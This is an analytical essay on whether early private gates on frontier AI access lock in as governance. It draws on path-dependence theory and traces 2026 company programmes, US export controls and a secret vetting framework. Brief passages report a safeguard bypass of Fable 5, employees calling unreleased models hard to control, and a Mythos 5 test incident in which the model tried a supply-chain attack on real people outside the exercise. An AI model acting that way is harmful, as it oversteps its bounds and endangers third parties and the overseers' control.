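# Do early private arrangements for controlling access to frontier AI become lasting governance?

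## What would it mean for an early arrangement to lock in?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. In 2026, companies that build such models began to set up gates around the strongest of them. A gate is a procedure by which some body decides who may use a resource. The early gates looked temporary. When the US company Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to chosen partners in April 2026, it wrote in its announcement, *Project Glasswing*, that this would give the defenders of critical software "a head start", which is a temporary advantage. Some temporary arrangements do end on time, but others last for decades. Typists still use a key layout that a Milwaukee printer arrived at around 1870 to stop his machine from jamming. Whether the gates around frontier AI fade or become the way the world governs the technology depends on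 what makes a temporary arrangement hard to leave.

### From typewriters to institutions

Social scientists use the term path dependence for a process in which early, partly accidental steps make it increasingly hard to change course later. This process can lead to lock-in, where an arrangement persists because leaving it has become too difficult, even if the reasons for it are gone.

The standard example of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, defined a path-dependent sequence as one in which remote events, including "happenings dominated by chance elements", can have an important influence on the outcome. Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer, had built a typewriter whose metal typebars clashed and stuck under the paper, where the typist could not see them. He rearranged the keys, which had been in alphabetical order, until the bars clashed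 less often. In 1873 the arms maker Remington took over the machine and finished the layout. QWERTY's position was still weak. At the start of the 1880s there can't have been many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rivals soon sold typewriters with no typebars at all. Some of these had a more sensible keyboard, with a home row of ten letters that could spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, just as better engineering was removing the original reason for the layout.

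David considered habit, conspiracy and government interference as explanations for QWERTY's persistence and thought none of them promising. He emphasized touch typing, which arrived late in the 1880s and which its teachers adapted from the start to the Remington keyboard. Offices wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices owned (he called this technical interrelatedness), so the whole system became cheaper to use as more people joined it. Retraining a typist was expensive, whereas a manufacturer could rearrange its keys at little cost, so the machines adapted to the typists, and the users' investment kept QWERTY in place.

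Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, brought the idea into political science and narrowed it. Scholars often use "path dependence" to mean only that history matters, which is true but not very helpful. Pierson kept the term for processes in which each step along a path makes the next step along it more likely, because switching to a once-plausible alternative becomes harder. He took four sources of this effect from the economist Brian Arthur: large set-up costs, learning by use, the benefit of doing what others do, and expectations about which option will win. All four could apply to controls on access to frontier AI. A vetting procedure costs money to build, its staff get better at running it, approved users arrange their work around it, and outsiders who expect it to last start preparing their applications.

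Pierson argues that politics is more prone to lock-in than markets are. A worker with a bad boss can look for another firm, but people who dislike a binding public rule usually cannot opt out. Unlike typewriter makers, those who hold authority can also use it to rewrite the rules in their own favour, so a small initial advantage grows.

### Arthur's adoption model

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, had reduced the process to a model small enough to work by hand, and the version that most people cite is his 1989 article, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. Two technologies, A and B, compete. People arrive one at a time, choose one and keep it. Half of them have a taste for A and half for B, and they arrive in random order. What each person gets is the value she puts on the technology herself plus a bonus for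 everyone who has already chosen it. Let the preferred technology be worth 10, the other 8, and each earlier adopter 0.5. If *a* people have already taken A and *b* have taken B, the payoffs are these:

| | Choosing A | Choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| Person who prefers A | 10 + 0.5*a* | 8 + 0.5*b* |
| Person who prefers B | 8 + 0.5*a* | 10 + 0.5*b* |

The first person to arrive chooses the option she prefers. After that, a person who prefers B chooses A only when 8 + 0.5*a* exceeds 10 + 0.5*b*, or when A's lead, *a* − *b*, exceeds 4. (In *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, the general formula for this threshold is the difference in taste divided by the bonus per adopter, here 2 / 0.5.) At a lead of exactly 4 she is indifferent, and we can suppose that she then chooses B. At a lead of 5 she chooses A, as does everyone after her, so the lead can only grow. By symmetry,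 B wins permanently once it leads by 5.

Each arrival moves the lead up or down by one with equal probability until it reaches +5 or −5. A random walk that starts midway between these limits takes an average of 5 × 5 = 25 steps to reach one of them, or about 20 if people who are indifferent toss a coin instead. Nobody can tell beforehand which limit it will reach. The first arrival raises her technology's chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent. In one market out of sixteen, the first five arrivals share a taste, and the contest ends with the fifth.

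Once A's lead is large enough that every newcomer chooses A, the lead keeps growing, and so does the subsidy needed to win back people who prefer B. When A is five ahead, a person who prefers B gains only 0.5 by taking A, so a subsidy of 0.6 on B would change her choice. Each newcomer adds 0.5 to that gain. When A is twenty-five ahead, she gains 10.5 by taking A, and the same subsidy would no longer be enough.

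Without the bonus, people who like A always choose A and people who like B always choose B, whichever is ahead. Luck still produces leads, but they grow only with the square root of the number of arrivals. After 10,000 people a typical lead is about 100, which leaves the leader with 50.5 per cent of the market. If each adopter subtracts value, as when users crowd onto a scarce resource, any lead corrects itself and the market again splits evenly. An early lead therefore locks in a market only when there is a bonus.

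Arthur's clear result depends on some strong assumptions. Nobody in the model can wait, and nobody owns A or B, so no one can cut a price or shut out a rival. If the bonus eventually levels off, the two technologies can share the market. Gates around AI models do have owners, who can change the terms at any time. The model is good evidence that lock-in can happen without anyone intending it, but it doesn't show that lock-in has happened at a particular gate.

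### Persistence is not proof of a mistake

Suppose everyone has the same taste. A's payoff starts at 10 and rises by 0.1 with each adopter, while B's starts at 8 and rises by 0.5. The first person takes A, and so does everybody else. After twenty adoptions, the next person gets 12 from A, but she would have got 18 from B if the first twenty had chosen it.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1995) argue in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that whether lock-in is an error depends on what people knew and what they could have done about it. They distinguish three cases. In the first, an early choice is durable but harmless, like parting one's hair on the left for life. In the second, the choice turns out badly but nobody could have known, so the result is regrettable but not inefficient in any useful sense. Only the third, which they call third-degree path dependence, is a real failure: a better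 arrangement was feasible, people had the information to see that it was better, and they still ended up with the worse one. They thought this was rare, because people who can see a large gain have every reason to organise and collect it. In the example above, an owner of B who knew about the 0.5 would pay the first few users to take it. Liebowitz and Margolis had also disputed the claim that QWERTY is inferior, so the best-known example of lock-in may be a poor example of error.

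As a warning about evidence this seems right. An old gate may simply be a good gate, and its age settles nothing.

The argument is less convincing as a reason to stop worrying. Pierson answered that a scholar doesn't need to prove that anyone made a mistake to explain why a society ended up where it did. He also pointed out that the argument relies on market forces to correct mistakes, and nobody can patent a better public institution or raise venture capital on the gains from founding one. David, in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, likewise complained that critics had presumed the wrong policy lessons. Whether an arrangement has locked in and whether it is bad are therefore separate questions.

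The opposite mistake is to judge stability by appearances. Mahoney and Thelen (2010), in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, described how institutions can change while seeming stable. Challengers can replace old rules (displacement), sometimes slowly, as when market institutions grew up next to state-run ones in China. They can also add new rules beside the old ones (layering), as when European conservatives who could not dismantle public pensions added voluntary private ones. In drift, the rules stay the same while circumstances change. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party, for example, held on to power partly by not redrawing electoral districts as voters left for the cities. In conversion, people put an unchanged rule to a new use.

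In their scheme, which of these happens depends on how easily defenders can block change and how much room the rules leave for interpretation. If defenders can block amendments, challengers add to precise rules, while vague rules drift. If defenders are weak, challengers replace precise rules and reinterpret vague ones. An access policy that admits "trusted" users leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Its operator could start by judging applicants on technical competence and later judge them on nationality, without changing the policy's wording.

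One of their cases complicates the definition of lock-in. Franklin Roosevelt had workers pay contributions into Social Security, the US public pension, partly to stop populists from expanding it recklessly. Decades later the populists were gone, and the same provision protected the programme from conservatives who wanted to cut it. The rule had outlasted its original purpose and gained a new one, along with new supporters.

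### Four tests

This literature yields four tests for any claim that an early arrangement has locked in.

1. The early choice could have gone otherwise.
2. Some mechanism feeds on itself, so that use of the arrangement makes further use more likely or departure more expensive.
3. The arrangement persists after its original reason has gone.
4. A feasible alternative existed, and moving to it became costlier with time.

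To show that a choice could have gone otherwise, one needs a real rival from the start, such as a competing proposal with backers, rather than an imaginary one. For the QWERTY keyboard, the Ideal keyboard was such a rival.

Loose claims of lock-in usually fail to show that the arrangement reinforces itself. Many arrangements last only because someone powerful wants them to, and they end when that person leaves office or loses interest. Such an arrangement may survive for a very long time, but it is not locked in in Arthur's sense. Evidence of self-reinforcement would be users investing in the arrangement because other users already have.

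We can tell whether an arrangement has outlasted its original reason only after that reason has gone, so this test is hard to apply to recent arrangements. While a model remains as dangerous as it was when its developer restricted it, the restriction is not evidence for or against lock-in. The Social Security example shows that we also have to check whether a new reason has replaced the old one.

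The test of the costlier alternative keeps Liebowitz and Margolis's requirement that the alternative be feasible. It drops their requirement that the alternative be better, because a good arrangement can also lock in. An arrangement that passes the tests of choice and mechanism while its original purpose still applies is path-dependent, and it may or may not lock in later.

### Names, addresses and the root zone

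The internet has a much longer governance record than AI does, and much of it concerns a few lists. An IP address is the number by which the network finds a connected machine. Two machines on the public internet cannot use the same address at the same time, so someone has to track who holds which block of numbers. A top-level domain is the last part of an internet name, such as .com or Kenya's .ke, and whoever runs one keeps the register of names that end in it. The root zone is the master list of top-level domains. Every name lookup starts from it, so ordinary users cannot reach names under a domain that is missing from the list.

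One accident in the early history of these lists did not lock in. On the ARPANET, the US research network that preceded the internet, machines were numbered in order of installation, so the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) was 1 and the University of Utah was 4. Each site also kept its own list of nicknames for the others. According to *The problem of future users*, a history of how engineers built the naming system, Peggy Karp of the MITRE Corporation proposed a standard set of names in 1971, and Robert Braden of UCLA objected that names of that kind were "a set of historical accidents". The engineers got rid of the accidents by building a layer of names over the numbers and then, over several years of argument, replacing the flat list of sites with a hierarchy of domains. The new system started operating on 15 December 1984 with GOV, EDU, COM, MIL and ORG, plus a domain for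 the old network.

The internet's small size must be a large part of why they could still escape. In 1982 it had at most 25 active networks and a few hundred computers, so nearly everyone who had to agree could take part in the same discussion. In terms of the tests, a feasible alternative existed and switching to it was still easy. The five names they chose in 1984 are all still in use, and changing them now would disrupt billions of people.

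### What exactly persists

The rules changed completely, but the same office, the Network Information Center at the Stanford Research Institute in California, continued to administer them. In 1973 it kept the network's directory, and its head, Elizabeth Feinler, was still maintaining a list of sites by hand. It went on to keep the official list of host names, and in 1984 it took charge of the master table of top-level domains.

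We therefore need to ask which parts of an arrangement have persisted, because each can last while the others change. The parts are the operator, who runs a gate or registry day to day; the authoriser, who can overrule or replace the operator; the seats from which people take part in decisions; and the rules about who gets what. Railways show the reverse of the Stanford case. A track gauge readily outlives every piece of equipment that uses it, as EH.net's *Path Dependence* notes, so a rule can survive the complete replacement of what it governs.

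The most important distinction is between operator and authoriser, because outsiders can easily confuse them. If a company vets applicants for its AI model but a government can reverse its decisions, the company is the operator and the government is the authoriser, even if no official ever looks at an application. A new authoriser may change the arrangement completely even if the same staff stay, while applicants may notice very little when only the operator changes. The number of seats a body gives out can also mislead, because the authoriser can still keep its power to overrule.

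What matters to outsiders is what they can do about an arrangement they dislike. The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), divided the possible responses into exit (leaving for a substitute) and voice (trying to change things from within). Here, voice means a formal or effective say in decisions. A believable threat to leave makes complaints more persuasive, but if leaving is very easy, the people who would have complained loudest leave first, and the organisation never hears their complaints.

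The people in Arthur's model have only exit, and only once, when they choose. Real users and governments can also argue. Lock-in makes exit harder, especially for a latecomer state, a government that had no part in setting up an arrangement and later wants a say in it. By then, the others have already made their investments. Unless the latecomer is rich enough to build a substitute, or can find partners to build one with, it can only argue for a say with people who know that it cannot easily leave.

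## Who decides who may use the strongest AI models?

When Anthropic opened Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, it alone decided who could use the model. It was both operator and authoriser, since it managed access and nobody outside the company could overrule its choices. Less than three months later, the US Commerce Department was deciding which organisations could use the model's next version.

### The companies' own gates

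Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model was very good at finding security flaws in software, and attackers could use it as easily as defenders. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about.

Access was by invitation. Anthropic chose eleven launch partners: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. It also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Price was not much of a barrier for partners. Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of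 output, but it set aside up to $100 million in usage credits. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offered the model through their cloud services, and Google builds rival models, so several of the first organisations admitted had a commercial interest in how access was controlled.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, from more than 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining, according to the company's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A successful attack on any of these organisations' code could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

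The announcement also suggests how long Anthropic thought it would need to restrict access. It expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027, which would end the defenders' head start. But Anthropic did not plan to close the programme then. It thought hundreds of thousands of organisations would need the strongest cyber tools, and that no developer yet had safeguards good enough to release them to everyone. In the meantime, it planned to add more rounds of partners and expand its Cyber Verification Program, which would give organisations Mythos-class capabilities for specific defensive tasks.

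In May, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme had three levels, according to the news site Claw Times. Ordinary users got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got a version with more precise safeguards, for work such as analysing malware. Defenders responsible for critical infrastructure could get GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive model.

On 10 August OpenAI added two tiers to its Daybreak programme. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, without the filters that screen everyone else's security requests. Daybreak Red gives them models that OpenAI trained specially for security research and testing. The main difference in access is between Blue and Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that, on the company's own test of advanced security requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per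 cent for ordinary users and 2 per cent for Blue users, while the Red model completed 95 per cent.

Both tiers are open to individuals and organisations. Applicants must prove their identity, accept monitoring and limits on use, and make legal attestations. Since 1 September, individuals have also needed a hardware security key. Firms that want to build the models into their own security products apply through OpenAI's *Daybreak Cyber partner program*, though OpenAI says applying does not guarantee access.

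Anthropic decided who got access by looking for the code whose failure would do the most damage, while OpenAI looked at who the applicants were and what they wanted to do. Each company wrote its own criteria and could change them.

### Executive Order 14409

US officials were already testing models by then. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On 5 May Commerce announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). These agreements covered testing, and the companies still chose their own users.

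On 2 June, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which linked the testing of models to the choice of who may use them (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. A developer can ask officials whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", a phrase that implies the government is the first trusted partner. The developer works with the government to select the others.

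The scheme is voluntary, and Trump added that nothing in that section authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. The companies had some influence on the terms. According to the lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft from May allowed the government up to 90 days, and some people in the industry had pushed for 14. Anthropic later wrote that it had worked closely with officials as they developed the approach behind the order.

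The denial of licensing applies only to the section on frontier models, and Trump left each department's existing legal authority intact in a later clause. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its existing authority over exports.

The order also did not define "covered frontier model," as the Congressional Research Service pointed out. A voluntary scheme would have gaps if a major developer stayed out or the review was too short to find the risks.

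### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a few Glasswing partners, and Fable 5 went to the general public. If a Fable user asked for certain kinds of help with cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic passed the request to a less capable model.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not immediately check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).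 The order also affected the NSA, which was using Mythos at the time, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*.

Officials had been alarmed by a report that researchers at Amazon, one of Glasswing's launch partners, had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The administration thought Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and let users do nothing they couldn't already do with weaker public models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Lutnick gave a broader reason in the letter to Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Officials feared that military intelligence users in China,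 Russia or other countries of concern could gain access to the models.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which officials confidentially tell a single company that it now needs a licence. Export controls usually work from lists of goods and technologies that companies can check. According to the *Harvard Law Review*'s *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick relied on two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other concerns military intelligence users from a set list of countries, but Lutnick's letter covered every foreign national.

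It is harder to say whether someone who uses a model over the internet has received an export. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The law firm Mayer Brown noted in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that companies read Commerce's advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 to mean that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill to give Commerce power over remote access was still pending in Congress, which suggests that many legislators thought Commerce lacked that power.

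Commerce's best argument is probably that access gradually gives the technology away through distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a huge number of answers from a stronger one. The *Harvard Law Review* essay has a good reply. The export rules don't count sharing compiled software with foreigners within the United States as a release, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code. If that slow extraction doesn't count, it is hard to see why distillation should.

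Challenges to the directive came quickly. In a letter dated 18 June, members of Congress asked Commerce to identify every legal authority it relied on (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. Anthropic complied but objected to the procedure. It wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

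On 26 June Lutnick let Mythos 5 return, but only for the organisations listed in Annex A of a second letter. About 100 regained access, and Anthropic described them as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. At the start of the month about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Glasswing, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Partners abroad had to wait, which made some allies uncomfortable.

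Commerce blocked access in its first letter, on 12 June, and went further in its second, on 26 June, by choosing who could have access. Anthropic still switched on the accounts, but for what it now called "the approved set of providers".

OpenAI was in a similar position, though it received no letter. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked it to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Sam Altman, its chief executive, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model". On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies.

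Accounts differ on who chose those companies. OpenAI's announcement described them as trusted partners whose participation "has been shared with the government". But Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved their participation. Wingrove and Metz reported the same. Approval means the government could have refused, whereas OpenAI could have shared a list it drew up alone. OpenAI also wrote that it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*. On 8 July the administration cleared the model for a broad launch.

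Lutnick had withdrawn the controls on Anthropic on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it specified that it would give officials early access to new models and their safeguards and set aside computing power for government research. It had also trained a filter that blocked the reported bypass in over 99 per cent of cases but flagged more harmless requests. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

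Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the withdrawn licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's lawyers noted that the letter set no criteria for reimposing the controls and gave no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The commitments also bound only Anthropic, so other developers had to guess what officials would expect of them.

Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 was at first available only to the approved US organisations, while Anthropic negotiated with officials over access for the other Glasswing partners in the US and abroad. Glasswing had been Anthropic's own programme in April, but by this point, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), Anthropic and the administration were continuing it together.

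### Gold Eagle and the unpublished framework

In mid-July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Trump had ordered such a clearinghouse on 2 June to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (The Next Web) relays a CNBC report of 17 July in which two people familiar with the matter said the government would now have to approve the partner lists of Glasswing and Daybreak. One of them said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of those approvals. Quartz (2026) similarly described the report as saying that companies would need Washington's agreement before bringing partners into any launch.

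A White House official disputed this, telling CNBC that participation is "voluntary" and denying that the government approves AI releases. If CNBC's sources are right, though, Gold Eagle is an example of what Mahoney and Thelen call conversion, because Trump's instruction to set up a clearinghouse for patches stayed the same while officials found another use for it within seven weeks.

Officials finished the framework for reviewing models by the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it, or when companies would start to use it. On 4 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met at the White House and agreed to the arrangement. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it, so the public and much of the industry did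 not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were.

The framework exempts lower-cost "open" models, according to press reporting by Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Access to these models would be hard to restrict after release anyway, because anyone can download their weights. But the administration had largely left their developers out when it previewed the framework, as Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. By then a coalition from the left and the right was asking for the framework to be published. Secrecy favors incumbents because a company that knows the threshold can plan its next model and release date around it, while a newcomer has to guess.

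Companies were interested in joining the trusted partner programme despite uncertainty about its terms. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly one of the hottest tickets in corporate America. This looks like the effect of expectations that Pierson described, though interest alone does not show that companies have invested much in the programme yet.

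The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News, and on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare. The article lists basic open questions about which models the framework covers, who has been able to read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Is it voluntary?

The companies have run the gates throughout. The authoriser changed in June, and since July the two sides have disagreed about who it is.

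| Date in 2026 | Event | Operator | Authoriser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Glasswing opens | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| May | Trusted Access for Cyber has three levels | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| 2 June | Glasswing expands; Trump signs the order | Anthropic | Anthropic, after talks with officials |
| 12 June | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Commerce |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 returns for listed organisations | Anthropic | Commerce |
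| 26 June | GPT-5.6 goes to about 20 companies | OpenAI | White House, by request |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls | Anthropic | Commerce, which can reimpose them |
| 8 July | GPT-5.6 cleared for a broad launch | OpenAI | The administration, in practice |
| Mid-July | Gold Eagle starts | Anthropic and OpenAI | Disputed |
| August to October | Unpublished framework; Daybreak Blue and Red | The companies | Disputed |

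Conner makes the fullest case against the word "voluntary" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank where he is a vice president. He concedes that no single step amounts to a licensing regime. But officials now set the standards, influence who gets early access and affect when a company can release a model, and he argues that these powers together function as a licence. He thinks OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 because it had just seen the government take Anthropic's models offline. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post on the site of the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion. Its author had predicted when Trump signed the order that it would create an involuntary preapproval regime, and by 26 June he thought he had been right.

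The White House's description has some merit. Trump expressly declined to create a licence, OpenAI accepted a request, and the largest companies agreed to the framework in August. The companies also did not oppose government involvement as such. Anthropic, for example, wanted strong regulation that would apply equally to every frontier developer.

But the two sides are partly describing different things. The White House official described companies' formal obligations, and Conner described what a company can expect if it refuses. What happens after a refusal matters more for identifying the authoriser, since Commerce overruled Anthropic on 12 June and kept the right to do it again. We know this from letters that reporters have seen, so the evidence is good for Anthropic's strongest models. It is reasonably good for GPT-5.6, since OpenAI confirmed that it had limited the release at the government's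 request. It is weaker for the partner lists since July, because CNBC's unnamed sources contradict an unnamed official and the document that might settle the matter is secret.

Commerce's position is also legally vulnerable, because the department would lose the tool it used in June if a court held that using a model over the internet is not an export. Government influence would then depend on the companies' willingness to cooperate, and no company has yet refused.

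Secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling whether officials use their power fairly. Conner imagines an administration that names the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejects its Democratic counterpart. The administration and Anthropic were already in conflict. In March the Defense Department had declared the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over limits on military use, and a federal judge then blocked parts of that decision. Even so, Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic asked for something similar in June. Under both proposals, the government would still authorise access, but under public rules.

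These access controls cover only some of the world's strong models. On the day CNBC reported on Gold Eagle, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, complained that other countries would not follow American rules. If good substitutes are available elsewhere, a trusted partner list gives its creators less control over who can use strong AI than they would like.

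### Keeping models inside the companies

By November, some people inside Anthropic and OpenAI were considering stricter limits that would keep future frontier models from the public altogether. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debate. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that these had been difficult to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the models could be released safely. Some wanted to reserve future models for internal use, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Because the sources are anonymous, it is hard to know how widespread either view is.

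One version of the idea would let outsiders benefit from the strongest models through products for business, science or mathematics, while keeping the models themselves internal. Anthropic replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that its responsibility also covered its own use of models. It added that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases.

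A company that kept a model to itself would, at least at first, run it, decide who may use it and be its only user. The executive order would not help the government much, because its 30 days of early access come before a planned release to trusted partners. If no release is planned, there is no date to count back from. Officials would have to rely on the company to offer access voluntarily, as Anthropic did in June for models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

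Export controls could also reach a developer's own employees. Lutnick's letter of 12 June covered Anthropic's foreign employees, who could not use Mythos 5 again until he exempted them two weeks later. His legal case is stronger for employees than for customers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay questions whether a customer who types a prompt receives any controlled technology, but says an employee with access to the weights probably does.

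## What have governments outside the United States obtained?

Governments outside the United States came late to the access controls that Anthropic, OpenAI and the US administration set up in 2026. They can ask for access, meaning the use of a model, or for voice, meaning a say in who else may use it and on what terms. US allies asked mostly for access. Some got it, often late or for an older model, but no ally appears to have gained a say over the partner lists.

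### Britain's tests and its refused exemption

Britain started from the best position. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had access to Mythos Preview in April. The model was the first to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. British officials learned early what the model could do, but only because Anthropic chose to give them access.

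On 12 June, the Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5. British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers that had built Fable 5 into their work lost it without warning. Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend lobbying the White House for an exemption. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that a source close to Trump told *The Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of one. Another official told the *New York Post* that exempting any country, even a G7 ally, would be "completely illogical", in a story reposted on the blog Awesome Capital as *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026). That objection is hard to follow, since the letter already distinguished between users by nationality.

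Officials also indicated that they would rather lift the controls for everyone than for one country, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. At the end of June, they lifted the controls on Fable 5 for everyone. Britain regained access through an agreement between Anthropic and the Commerce Department, and its own lobbying seems to have made little difference.

The institute was testing Mythos 5 by July. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined an incident from those tests in which the model tried to attack real people outside the exercise through software they rely on, known as a supply-chain attack. On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first. The *Financial Times* reported that this had never happened before with a major model, and that comparable US organisations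 did get early access. Anthropic gave no public explanation.

At first this looked as if it might be one company's decision about one model, because the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days earlier. By 25 September it looked less isolated, as *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get the next models from either company. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said that the institute would keep its early access after all, following what *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) described as a White House hold. If that description is right, even an allied state's safety tests had come to need the US government's authorisation.

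British observers disagreed about how long the access could last. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argued that Washington now treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network of testing institutes could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British strategy that relied on the institute for more than two years "unserious". The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex blamed the reliance on voluntary testing and wanted governments to make independent testing mandatory. Britain does have something to trade, because the institute has more overall capacity than its US counterpart. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, pointed out that American officials and companies therefore also lose information when it cannot test a model.

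### The European Union's three months

In the spring OpenAI gave the European Commission, the EU's executive, access to a new model. Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). At the end of May Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, becoming the first EU agency to get Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure (Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*).

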